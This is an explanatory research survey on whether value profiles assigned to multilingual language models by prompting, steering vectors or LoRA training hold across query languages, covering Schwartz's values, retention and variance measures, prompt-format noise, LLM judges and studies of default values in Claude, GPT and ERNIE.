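# Do value profiles assigned to multilingual language models hold across languages?

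## What does it mean to give a model a value profile, and for the profile to hold in another language?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and most current models can answer in many languages. People ask these models for facts and for advice on questions with no single right answer, such as whether to change careers or how to treat a difficult relative. Such advice favors some values over others. A value profile is a set of scores or priorities over several named values, for example high self-direction and low tradition. An assigned profile is one that a user, developer or researcher deliberately gives a model. Because the same model answers in many languages, it matters whether a profile assigned in one language still applies to its answers in the others.

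Suppose a user writes in English that they value making their own choices more than keeping up tradition, and wants all later advice to respect that. A week later, the user asks in Korean whether to leave the family business. The parents built the firm and expect the user to take over, but the user would rather do something else. This example is invented, but such conflicts between values are common. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a conflict between values in a quarter of the requests for personal advice.

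A stable answer in Korean can differ from the English answer in many ways. It may use the polite forms that Korean calls for, or suggest how to break the news to a father. But like the English answer, it gives the most weight to the user's wish to choose their own life, and less to the custom of passing the firm from parent to child.

When the answer is unstable, that order reverses with the language. In Korean, the model starts with what the parents gave up, treats leaving as the choice that needs justifying, and recommends staying at the firm a few more years, even though it encouraged leaving when asked the same question in English.

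The recommendation alone is a poor guide to whether the profile has held. A model could advise the user to leave the firm in both languages but rely on different values, in English because the choice belongs to the user and in Korean because the firm is losing money and a salaried job is safer. The same priorities can also properly lead to different advice if, for example, the user mentions a sick parent only in the Korean message.

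(The word "values" needs a caveat when it applies to a program. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests given to language models, use such words for systematic patterns in a model's output and make no claim about an inner state. That is enough for the Korean example, where the user only needs the advice to follow a certain pattern.)

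### Ten values in a circle

The theory of values that researchers most often apply to models, according to Ye and colleagues, comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He names ten:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
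- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: personal success by social standards of competence
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations
- tradition: respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of the people one deals with often
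- universalism: understanding, tolerance and protection of all people and of nature

After universalism the list returns to self-direction, so the ten values form a circle. Neighbours on the circle share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a later version of the theory that divides the same circle into 19 values.

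A person's score on a single value predicts rather little about what they will do, because most choices serve one value at the expense of another. In one of Schwartz's studies, 90 students in Israel divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Among those who ranked benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative split. In the other three combinations, including high benevolence with high power, between 35% and 43% did. A profile therefore covers several values, and a low score in it matters as much as a high one.

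A short instruction also leaves some values unspecified. The user in the example named two of the ten values, but the question about the family business involves others. Schwartz distinguishes tradition, which is deference to customs and ideas, from conformity, which is deference to people such as parents, teachers or bosses. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), he lists "honoring parents and elders" as a marker item for conformity and "family security" as one for security. So a user who ranks tradition low has not said anything about obeying a father. If the model infers the missing ranking from the circle, it will rank conformity low too, because conformity is next to tradition. If it follows what is usual in Korean writing about families, it may rank conformity high. Some of the instability between languages could therefore involve values that the profile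 left out.

Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to score people on the ten values. Each item briefly describes someone, such as a person who likes to do things in their own original way, and asks "How much like you is this person?" The six answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and respondents never rate a value by name. The score for a value is the average over its items. Some people give high ratings throughout, so Schwartz subtracts each respondent's overall average. Suppose the user averages 3.5 over the whole questionnaire, 5.0 on self-direction and 2.0 on tradition. Their profile then has +1.5 for self-direction and −1.5 for tradition. A general tendency to give higher ratings in Korean than in English would raise all the raw scores together without changing this profile.

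The World Values Survey (WVS) records the values of whole populations. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, researchers have run it in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries, and began an eighth wave in January 2024. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The second concerns how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, which is very close to the subject of the Korean question.

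Researchers use the WVS to judge whether a model's answers resemble those of people in a particular country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and three other models this way, using 101 questions derived from the survey and prompts that name one of 13 countries. An instruction to answer as, for or about the people of a named country is a cultural framing. It differs from a value profile because the average view in South Korea, for example, is only weak evidence of what an individual user wants. Schwartz also warns that several values can lie behind any one attitude, so a handful of survey answers on work or religion does not convert neatly into scores on his ten values.

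### Three ways to assign a profile

A model with no assigned profile still expresses some values, called its default values. There are three main ways to change them.

The simplest is a prompt. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, use short instructions that name one value and define it, for instance "You value Stimulation" with a gloss on excitement and novelty. Poole and Jahanbakhsh start from a user's PVQ scores and compare two kinds of prompt. One describes the complete profile, with a priority label for each of the 19 values. The other mentions only the values that matter for the question at hand, and it picks them by a small calculation. A language model acting as a labeller gives each value v a relevance score r of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question, and the method multiplies this by the user's centred score u:

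s(v) = u(v) × r(v)

The two values with the highest products become the targets. The prompt also names up to two relevant values on which the user scores below their own average, and marks them as low priorities. Suppose the labeller rates self-direction, tradition and conformity as fully relevant to the family business and security as half relevant, and the user scores +1.5, −1.5, −0.8 and +0.2 on them. The products are 1.5, −1.5, −0.8 and 0.1. If no other value is relevant, the model is told to favour self-direction and security and to play down tradition and conformity. If the labeller rated the Korean wording of the question differently from the English one, the prompt could name different values even before the model answers.

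Another method changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model runs. Researchers compare text that expresses a value with text that does not to find a direction in the activations, called a steering vector. They add this vector to the activations during generation to strengthen the value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh make one vector per value and add the vectors for the two target values. The profile therefore determines which vectors are added, and the prompt need not include the user's words.

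Training changes the weights the model runs on. Poole and Jahanbakhsh build pairs of advice texts for each value, one that strongly expresses the value and one that does not. They then train the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. The original model stays fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. Each value has its own adapter.

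### Which language is which

"In another language" can mean several things, because the profile, the question, the answer, and the texts used to compute a steering vector or train the model can each be in a different language.

The source language is the language in which someone wrote, trained or extracted the profile. For a prompt, this is the language of the instruction, and for a steering vector or an adapter, it is the language of the data. If a Korean user fills in the PVQ in Korean but receives an adapter trained on English advice, the source language is English. The query language is the language in which the model receives its questions. In the family-business example, the source language is English and the query language is Korean. Han and colleagues use almost the same combination with steering vectors. They extract the vectors from English contexts and also give the steered models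 the PVQ in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) uses test dilemmas translated from Chinese in an evaluation with prompts in six languages. This complicates comparisons across languages, because a question in Spanish may still describe a situation that is more familiar to a Chinese reader.

The model usually answers in the query language, though a user can type in Korean and ask for a reply in English. In questionnaire studies the answer may contain hardly any language, since the model only picks an option. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, study an extreme case, a commercial model named JEV that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They describe a Saudi or an American respondent to the model and then ask it survey questions, in English and in Arabic. One of their set-ups pairs an English description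 with Arabic questions and an Arabic description with English ones. This can separate the effect of the instruction's language from that of the question's language. In a fully translated test both change together, so a difference in the answers could come from either.

### Default values and assigned profiles

Whether a model's default values differ between languages is a separate question from whether an assigned profile overrides those defaults in each language, though people often confuse the two. Without instructions, a model might lean towards family duty in Korean and independence in English, yet still put self-direction first in both languages when a user asks it to. Another model might have the same defaults in both languages but follow an English instruction only loosely when the question is in Korean.

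A profile can shift a model's answers equally in two languages and still leave them different. Suppose that, without a profile, a model's answers score 4.5 on self-direction in English and 3.5 in Korean, and that the profile adds one point in each language. The Korean answers still give self-direction less weight, at 4.5 against 5.5. The profile has held if the user only wanted the model to give self-direction more weight than before. If the user wanted a particular balance of values, the answers have it in at most one of the languages.

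To tell these cases apart, a study has to question the same model with and without the profile, in both languages. Asseri and Asseri include such a baseline by also asking every question without describing a respondent, in English and in Arabic. They assign a nationality, sometimes with an age group and a gender, so their design separates the model's defaults from the effect of the assignment for a cultural framing, but does not test a value profile as such. Studies that assign nothing can only measure defaults.

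Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) belong to that last group, and the title of their paper, *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, names two hypotheses about defaults. A polyglot model answers like one person who speaks many languages. It would give the same answer in English and German when asked whether it is important to protect the environment. A multitude answers like a group of people who each speak one language. It would, for example, reliably agree in English and disagree in German that work is a duty towards society. Labat and colleagues put questions from the European Values Study, a survey related to the WVS, to models in eight European languages, and neither hypothesis fitted all the questions.

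Neither hypothesis settles how an assigned profile will behave. With a polyglot, there is one set of answers to shift, so an English instruction that shifts it should also have an effect in Korean, provided that the model follows English instructions when the question is in Korean. With a multitude, the answers start out different in each language, and the instruction has to work in every one. It might well do so, since a firm enough instruction could produce the same answer from quite different starting points. But a multitude does change how much the profile has to override, and that amount varies with the subject. Labat and colleagues found that answers differed most by language on questions about work and family, including the duty to care for ailing parents. Korean was not among their languages, but if the pattern extends to it, advice on leaving a family business is a demanding test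 of any assigned profile.

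## How can a change of values be told from a change of wording?

Questioning a model with and without the profile separates the profile's effect from the model's default values. But even trivial changes, such as reordering a questionnaire's options, can change the answers, so a tester also needs to know how much the scores vary under such changes.

### Gain, level and retention

Take one value, such as self-direction, in one language. The baseline b is the model's score without a profile. The gain g is the change in that score when the profile is in force, and the level is the score that results:

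level = b + g

For a value the profile should lower, such as tradition, g is negative. Retention is the gain in the query language divided by the gain in the source language, so a retention of 100% in Korean means the profile moved the Korean answers as much as it moved the English ones.

Here is an invented example, with a profile written in English and self-direction scored from 1 to 6.

| Query language | Baseline | Gain | Level | Retention |
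|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | source |
| Korean | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Swahili | 3.3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 50% |

The profile works in all three languages, but the answers are less alike with it. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 0.9 to 1.5.

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, makes the reason visible. Each language's level differs from the mean level by (b − mean b) + (g − mean g). Squaring this sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product, and averaging over the languages gives

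var(level) = var(b) + var(g) + 2cov(b, g)

The covariance, cov(b, g), is positive when languages with high baselines also have large gains. In the example, var(b) is 0.14, var(g) is 0.06 and cov(b, g) is 0.09. The variance of the levels is therefore 0.14 + 0.06 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.38, almost three times the variance of the baselines.

Unequal gains add var(g) to the variance across languages, so the profile makes the scores more uniform only if cov(b, g) is below −var(g)/2, which requires larger gains where the baseline was low. If the English and Swahili gains in the table were swapped, the covariance would be −0.09, the levels would be 4.8, 4.5 and 4.5, and the variance would fall to 0.02. But English, the source language, would then have the smallest gain, so retention would be 150% in Korean and 200% in Swahili. If retention were exactly 100% everywhere, the variance would stay at 0.14, its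 value without a profile, so neither measure can replace the other.

Retention can also mislead when the source gain is small. If the English default was already close to the assigned profile, the profile might move the English score by only 0.1, and a modest Korean gain of 0.3 would then count as 300% retention. It helps to report both gains next to the ratio.

A comparison of whole profiles needs a distance. A simple one takes the centred score p(v) of each of K values in languages A and B:

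d(A, B) = √( (1/K) × Σ [pA(v) − pB(v)]² )

Suppose the English scores for self-direction, security, conformity and tradition are +1.4, −0.1, −0.6 and −1.2, and the Korean scores are +0.8, +0.1, +0.2 and −1.0. The distance between the two profiles is 0.52. Conformity accounts for almost 60% of the squared total, although the user in the family-business example never mentioned it. Reports should therefore also give the difference for each value. The same formula, with the user's target profile in place of language A, measures how far the answers in each language are from what the user asked for. The English answers may well miss that target too.

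Some researchers compare distributions of answers rather than average scores. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) uses the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures the minimum movement of probability between answer options needed to make two distributions match, counting both how much moves and how far. Shifting all of a model's probability from "agree" to "strongly agree" gives a distance of one step on the scale, while shifting it to "strongly disagree" gives three.

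### The noise floor

These numbers are hard to interpret until the tester knows the noise floor, which is how much answers vary within one language because of format changes that don't affect meaning.

Labat and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure the effect of prompt format alongside that of language, though only for default values. Their Multilingual European Value Survey contains 142 human-translated questions in eight languages, of which they used the 24 with a five-point answer scale. They first tested over thirty models on ten of these questions, then gave the other 14 to the seven models whose most frequent answer made up more than 40% of all their answers. Each question had 5,760 variants, combining eight languages, all 120 orders of the five options, letters or numbers as labels, and three prompt endings (nothing after the final colon, a space, or a new line).

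The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most frequent answer to a question 59% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random choice. The figure is 77% if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as one answer, and likewise for disagreement. But both percentages pool all eight languages, so they can't distinguish a model whose answers differ between Czech and French from one whose answers vary within Czech.

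For that, Labat and colleagues calculate the mutual information between the answer R and some feature X of the prompt:

I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X)

H(R) is the entropy of the answers, a measure in bits of how hard they are to predict, and H(R | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. If knowing the language of a question makes the answer no easier to predict, the result is zero. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the three-way scale, the result was 0.187 bits for the language of the question and 0.211 for the order of the options, so shuffling the options affected the answers about as much as changing the language. The result was only 0.010 for the label type and 0.032 for the end of the prompt.

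Comparing raw bits slightly favours order over language, because sorting the answers into 120 small groups makes order look informative partly by chance. On that measure, language is ahead of order in only three of the seven models, but it is ahead in all seven once Labat and colleagues normalise for this. Either way, a test that uses one fixed format per language could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the language.

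Averaged over the seven models, language was most informative on these four statements:

- to fully develop your talents, you need a job (0.56 bits)
- caring for a seriously ill or fragile parent is mainly the adult child's duty (0.43)
- work should come first, even at the cost of spare time (0.39)
- having children is a duty to society (0.38)

It was least informative (0.12 bits) for the statement that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Every model most often disagreed with that statement in every language. Answers were almost as uniform for three other statements, one on homosexual couples as parents and two on protecting the environment. Labat and colleagues suspect that this uniformity comes from training against harmful output, because such training targets discrimination but hardly touches work ethic or family duty.

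High variation in answers does not prove a split between languages. Answers to the statement that many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated were as hard to predict as answers to the one about work and spare time, with an entropy of 1.34 bits out of a possible 1.58 for each. Yet knowing the language removed 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the work statement and only 0.20 about the environmental one, where more of the variation lay within each language. Models also differ on the same question. On care for parents, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct mostly agreed in all eight languages, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly agreed in three and mostly disagreed in five. On work as a duty to society, which Labat and colleagues use to illustrate a "multitude", no model mostly disagreed in any language.

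Some models change their PVQ answers even when the same prompt is repeated. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire's 40 items to four small models ten times each, with identical wording and no assigned profile. Answers changed at least once on 0% of items for Mistral-7B, 52.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 77.5% for Llama-3-8B and 100% for GLM4-9B. But when Du and colleagues made minor changes to the prompts, Mistral-7B's answers matched its original ones only about a fifth of the time. Repeating the same prompt therefore underestimates the noise in a model's answers, so the format has to vary as well.

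Larger models have the same weakness. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with survey data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who compared the same model in two languages, but reversed the options in one, could therefore find a gap as large as a real difference between countries.

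Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, which is a cultural framing rather than a value profile. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the human answers were from each other. With automatically optimised prompts that included worked examples, the ratio was 1.94. Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because national averages lie closer together than individual people's answers do, and the models' answers resemble those of a single respondent. The result is still a reason not to assume that a prompt has produced the intended views. Khan and colleagues grant that stable preferences may exist in narrower settings, and recommend that researchers publish their test design in advance and let others try to refute the result.

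Noise from prompt format affects gains and retention more than single scores, because each is calculated from several scores. Suppose a change of format typically moves a self-direction score by 0.4. The English and Korean gains in the table differ by 0.3, but four scores go into that difference, one with and one without the profile in each language. If their errors are independent, the combined error is 0.4 × √4 = 0.8, and a test with a single format could not detect the difference. Averaging over 100 formats divides the error by ten, to 0.08, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.3. Using the same formats with and without the profile reduces the error further, because some of it is then the same in both scores and cancels in the subtraction.

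### How survey settings change the result

Many studies compare a model's answers with those of real populations, but the same model can look close to people or far from them depending on how the comparison is set up. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested this with WVS questions in English, German and Czech. He used four models of seven to nine billion parameters, without assigning them a profile, and compared their answers with survey data from the United States, Britain, Germany and Czechia. He also used data from Iran and China as a check with more distant cultures.

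He varied whether the model replied with a bare number or wrote out its reasons first (chain-of-thought prompting). He also varied whether it always chose the most probable next word (greedy decoding) or drew from the probable words at random (sampling), as chatbots usually do. To measure the model's distance from a population, he rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model's answers and the national means.

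Distances between countries give a scale for judging how far a model's answers are from people's. The United States and Britain are 0.009 apart on this measure, the United States and Iran 0.046, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When Mistral gave reasons and its words were sampled, its answers in English were 0.022 from the American ones, about as close as two Western countries. With greedy decoding and the same prompts, the distance was 0.188, about four times that between Americans and Iranians. Greedy decoding increased the distance from the American data for all four models, with and without reasons, so studies that rely on it tend to understate how similar a model's answers are to people's.

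The settings also change the apparent effect of language. When EuroLLM replied with bare numbers under greedy decoding, its English answers were a distance of 0.165 from the American data and its German answers 0.284. With sampling, the distances were 0.059 and 0.094. The gap between the languages shrank from 0.119 to 0.035, although the model and the questions were the same.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model's average answers can match people's even when the correlations between its answers do not. People's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for a model, and measures the distance between the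 two tables of correlations. Between countries, this "self-correlation distance" ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For Mistral, in the setting that brought its averages so close to the American ones, it was 1.62, because its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's. Comparing only the averages would have overstated the similarity. Some of the extra correlation may come from the procedure, since Libovický gave the model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, where it could see its earlier answers.

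He recommends having the model give reasons before its answer, drawing at least 100 samples, and using more than one measure of distance. Most earlier studies drew between one and ten samples. The advice on reasons needs to be checked for each model, because with sampling, giving reasons first brought three of the four models closer to the American data but moved EuroLLM further away, from a distance of 0.059 to 0.125.

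### Translation and words for values

A bad translation can change the meaning of a question before the model sees it. If the researcher translates both the instruction that assigns the profile and the questions, either translation can introduce an error. Labat and colleagues therefore used questionnaires that survey teams had already used with people in each country. Libovický started from machine translation and had native speakers correct it against the official World Values Survey wording.

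Neither method removes every difference. In one of Libovický's corrected questions, the English scale ends at "strongly disagree" and the German one at "überhaupt keine Zustimmung" ("no agreement at all"). Someone who mildly rejects the statement might well choose that end of the scale in German but not in English. Labat and colleagues found that the survey files matched some questions with the wrong text in another language. They had to realign the texts, and 142 of the 172 questions they had selected remained. A simple precaution is to test two independent translations of each question in the same language and count the difference between the answers as noise.

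Some words for values have no exact equivalent in other languages. The Korean word *hyo* names what children owe their parents, and the usual English translation, "filial piety", is a phrase few English speakers use at home. Telling a model to rank *hyo* low is therefore different from telling it to rank tradition or conformity low. The PVQ avoids part of this problem because its items never name a value. Schwartz's circle provides another check, since in every language the answers on self-direction should rise with those on stimulation and fall as those on tradition and conformity rise. If they don't in Swahili, the Swahili score measures something else, and we can learn little about the profile from low retention there.

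### Response styles, forced choices, refusals and ceilings

Models, like people, differ in how they use a rating scale, regardless of their views on the question. Schwartz's centred scores correct for a model that rates everything higher in Korean, but not for one whose Korean answers cluster around the middle. If the Korean answers lie only half as far from their average as the English ones, a centred score of +1.5 becomes +0.75, and the profile seems half as strong even though the model's values haven't changed.

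*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models represented different countries, the scores for all the countries tested lay close together and near the centre on almost all of six cultural dimensions. Such compression leaves the order of the values in a profile intact, so it helps to compare the order in each language as well as the scores. Dividing each profile by its own spread also undoes compression, but it can make a profile that is actually weaker in Korean look as strong as the English one, so the raw scores are still needed.

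The answer options can also affect the result. Khan and colleagues repeated a test in which GPT-4o had seemed to value human lives differently by nationality. With a four-point scale that forced it to prefer one country in each pair, they also found a ranking of countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. So a forced choice can turn a negligible leaning into a clear preference, and such a leaning might well differ between languages. But a value profile describes priorities, and a model that can always answer "no preference" may never reveal any. Running the test with and without the neutral option would show how much of a difference between languages depends on forcing a choice.

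A more basic weakness of questionnaires is that users mostly ask models for advice, not ratings. Labat and colleagues took the most probable option label as a model's answer, and they point to evidence that such labels do not always match what a model writes when it can answer freely. Khan and colleagues had models rate cover letters rewritten in contrasting cultural styles. Asking for reasons before the rating strongly affected the preference between long-term and short-term orientation but had almost no effect on the preference concerning hierarchy. Libovický notes that a model may endorse a value in a survey and still write texts based on other values, and knows of no method that rules this out. A test of an assigned profile should therefore also have the model write advice on concrete dilemmas in each language.

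Models sometimes refuse to answer personal questions on the grounds that they have no life or opinions. This distorts a comparison if they refuse more often in one language, especially on the most sensitive items. Libovický left out questions on income, health and personal experience, and replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life". This reduces refusals, but it also changes the question from what the model would choose for itself to what matters to people in general. Such rewording would change the PVQ considerably, because it asks how much a described person is "like you". Researchers can also count refusals separately and compare two languages only on the items that the model answered in both.

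A ceiling effect occurs when a score has no room left to rise. With a baseline of 5.4 on the six-point scale, no profile can add more than 0.6. If the baseline in another language is 4.0, a larger gain is possible there, and retention may exceed 100% even though the profile works no better. Ceilings also distort the variance formula, because small gains where baselines are high make the covariance negative and the languages look more uniform. The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale. All seven models already reject Labat and colleagues' statement on men's right to jobs in all eight languages, so a profile that stressed equality could hardly show an effect. Harder dilemmas, with default answers near the middle, leave room in both directions. Another option is to divide the gain by the available room. In the invented example this gives 1.2/1.8 = 67% in English, 0.9/2.4 = 38% in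 Korean and 0.6/2.7 = 22% in Swahili, a steeper decline than the raw gains suggest.

### When a model does the judging

Researchers usually have another language model score written advice. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on five tasks in a total of 25 languages. The tasks had reference answers, such as correct answers to reading questions, and the material was the same in every language. The judges scored only these reference answers, so a good judge should have approved all of them in every language. The study did not involve value profiles.

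As a measure of agreement Fu and Liu use Fleiss' kappa, with each language in the role of a separate rater:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Verdicts tended to agree with the English ones more in European languages such as Spanish and German than in low-resource languages such as Telugu. Neither a larger model nor training on multilingual data reliably improved agreement.

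Some of these judges were more consistent than the figure of 0.3 suggests. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to the reading questions, and its kappa was 0.14. But two raters who each accept 97.7% of answers at random would agree 95.4% of the time, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about 96% agreement between languages. Llama-3.3 accepted 79% and had a kappa of 0.07, which corresponds to about 69% agreement, a serious inconsistency. Kappa should therefore be reported with raw agreement, and also with accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake in every language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested a judge whose highest kappa, 0.55, came on a data set where only 56% of its verdicts were right. Its kappa was just 0.24 on the data set where it was most accurate, at 74%.

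Some of a judge's errors change the measured gain and others don't. If a judge rates every Swahili answer half a point too high, the baseline and the level both rise by half a point, so the gain is unaffected, but the levels can no longer be compared between languages. If a judge's Swahili is so poor that it detects only half of any difference between answers, the measured gain is half the true gain. Such a judge could produce the 50% retention in the invented example even if the profile had held completely, with a true gain of 1.2.

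Researchers seldom check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of computational-linguistics papers and found 650 about using language models as judges. Only 33 of them used such judges to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge, and in many the researchers trusted its scores too readily, although model judges often overestimate quality in low-resource languages.

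Native speakers should therefore score a sample of answers in each language, with and without the profile, because this is the only way to check whether the judge understates the gain. Fu and Liu found that combining several judges makes the verdicts more consistent, and that yes-or-no verdicts vary less between languages than grades from 1 to 5. For the family-business question, this suggests asking the judge whether the advice puts the user's own choice before the parents' wishes, rather than asking for a self-direction score.

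## How do a model's own values shift with the language of the question?

To hold in Korean, an assigned profile has to override the values that the model already expresses in Korean. Researchers have studied these default values far more than assigned profiles. They mostly agree that changing the language of a question changes some of the answers, but disagree about how large the effect is and whether it brings the answers closer to the views of people who speak the language.

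### Claude in 20 languages

The broadest evidence comes from *Claude's values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study by Anthropic, which develops Claude. It sampled 309,815 real conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, and it did not assign a value profile. It drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations per model in each language.

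To measure Claude's values, the researchers started with 3,307 that an earlier study had found in its responses and grouped them by hand into 339. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Some values tend to appear together. Warm replies, for example, are often encouraging and less often rigorous, so a single number can place a conversation between warmth and rigour. The researchers found four such axes using a statistical procedure that compresses many labels into a few dimensions. Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

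People also ask for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often than Russian speakers, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it treated the same request alike in both. Anthropic therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. Differences between the languages remained on all four axes:

| Axis | Leans to the first end in | Leans to the second end in |
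|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Deference means accommodating what the user wants, and execution means giving a polished, confident answer instead of dwelling on uncertainty. The languages differed most on warmth and candour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more humour and polite language and affirmed people's ideas more. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

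For scale, Anthropic's figures for its three models place the average Opus 4.7 conversation 0.24 standard deviations towards caution on the axis from deference to caution, and the average Sonnet 4.6 conversation 0.14 towards deference. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations. A gap of that size between two languages would be hard to notice in a single piece of advice, but it could matter across millions of conversations.

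The four axes are of limited use for a conflict like the one over the family business, because they mostly describe how Claude helps. Claude could be just as warm in Korean as in English and still put the parents' wishes first only in Korean. The axes leave out 85% of the variation, which could include much of such a difference. The labels are another weak point because a Claude model assigned them. If that model counted customary Arabic courtesies as warmth, it would label Claude's Arabic responses as warmer even when they gave the same advice.

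Anthropic does not yet know what causes the differences. It raises the possibility that training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant data. The kind of text may also matter, for instance if professional writing makes up more of the data in some languages than in others. The amount of data alone would not explain why Dutch, which has far less text than English, is the language Anthropic singles out for candour.

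Some separate evidence suggests that the kind of training text matters. A study in *Nature*, reported in *Fortune* by Osmonbekov (2026), found that Chinese state-controlled media enter the training data of language models and can influence their answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A model learns from what people publish in a language, which may be quite different from what most speakers of that language think.

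### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

The best-known evidence that models take on the culture of the language they are questioned in is *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, which Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The study is now dated because it tested GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, an older model from the Chinese company Baidu. As Dolan (2026) explains in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, the researchers gave both models standard tests from cultural psychology. They ran each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, and reset the model after every run.

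Four of the seven tests concerned social orientation, or whether someone puts their own goals or the group's first. This is close to Schwartz's opposition between self-direction on one side and conformity and tradition on the other. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*). They also chose between pairs of circles whose overlap represented how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. In Chinese, both models gave more weight to the group and chose circles with more overlap.

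The other three tests measured styles of thinking rather than values. In Chinese, for example, the models more often explained behaviour by a person's situation than by their character, and rated it more likely that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers as adults.

Lu, Song and Zhang also tested a task closer to ordinary use, asking the model to help choose an insurance slogan, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). The model was more likely in Chinese than in English to recommend a slogan about the family's future over one about the customer's own peace of mind. A shift like this matters more to someone asking about a family business than a rating on a scale does.

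The researchers told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards usually rest on Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In studies of people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ, but across 100 runs of one test on one model, it reflects only how much the model's answers vary between runs, which can be very little.

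*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o read about a friend with symptoms of depression, in English or Chinese. Its average rating of the depression was 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese. With standard deviations of about 4, that difference gives an effect size (d) of about 0.4, close to what psychologists call a medium effect. The likelihood that GPT-4o would recommend a therapist differed much more, at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese (d of about 1.5), which a user might notice.

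Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu, Song and Zhang used only 4 to 12 items per test. This criticism is serious because running an item 100 times doesn't make up for having few items. If the Chinese translation of one statement is slightly off, all 100 runs repeat the error.

Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of their four main experiments and gave them to eight models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. In their first experiment, the average scores in Chinese and English were 0.005 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 (d = 0.045). Adding a sentence about how people grow and change raised the scores by 0.165. In the other experiments, language affected a few models on particular tasks, but not in a consistent direction.

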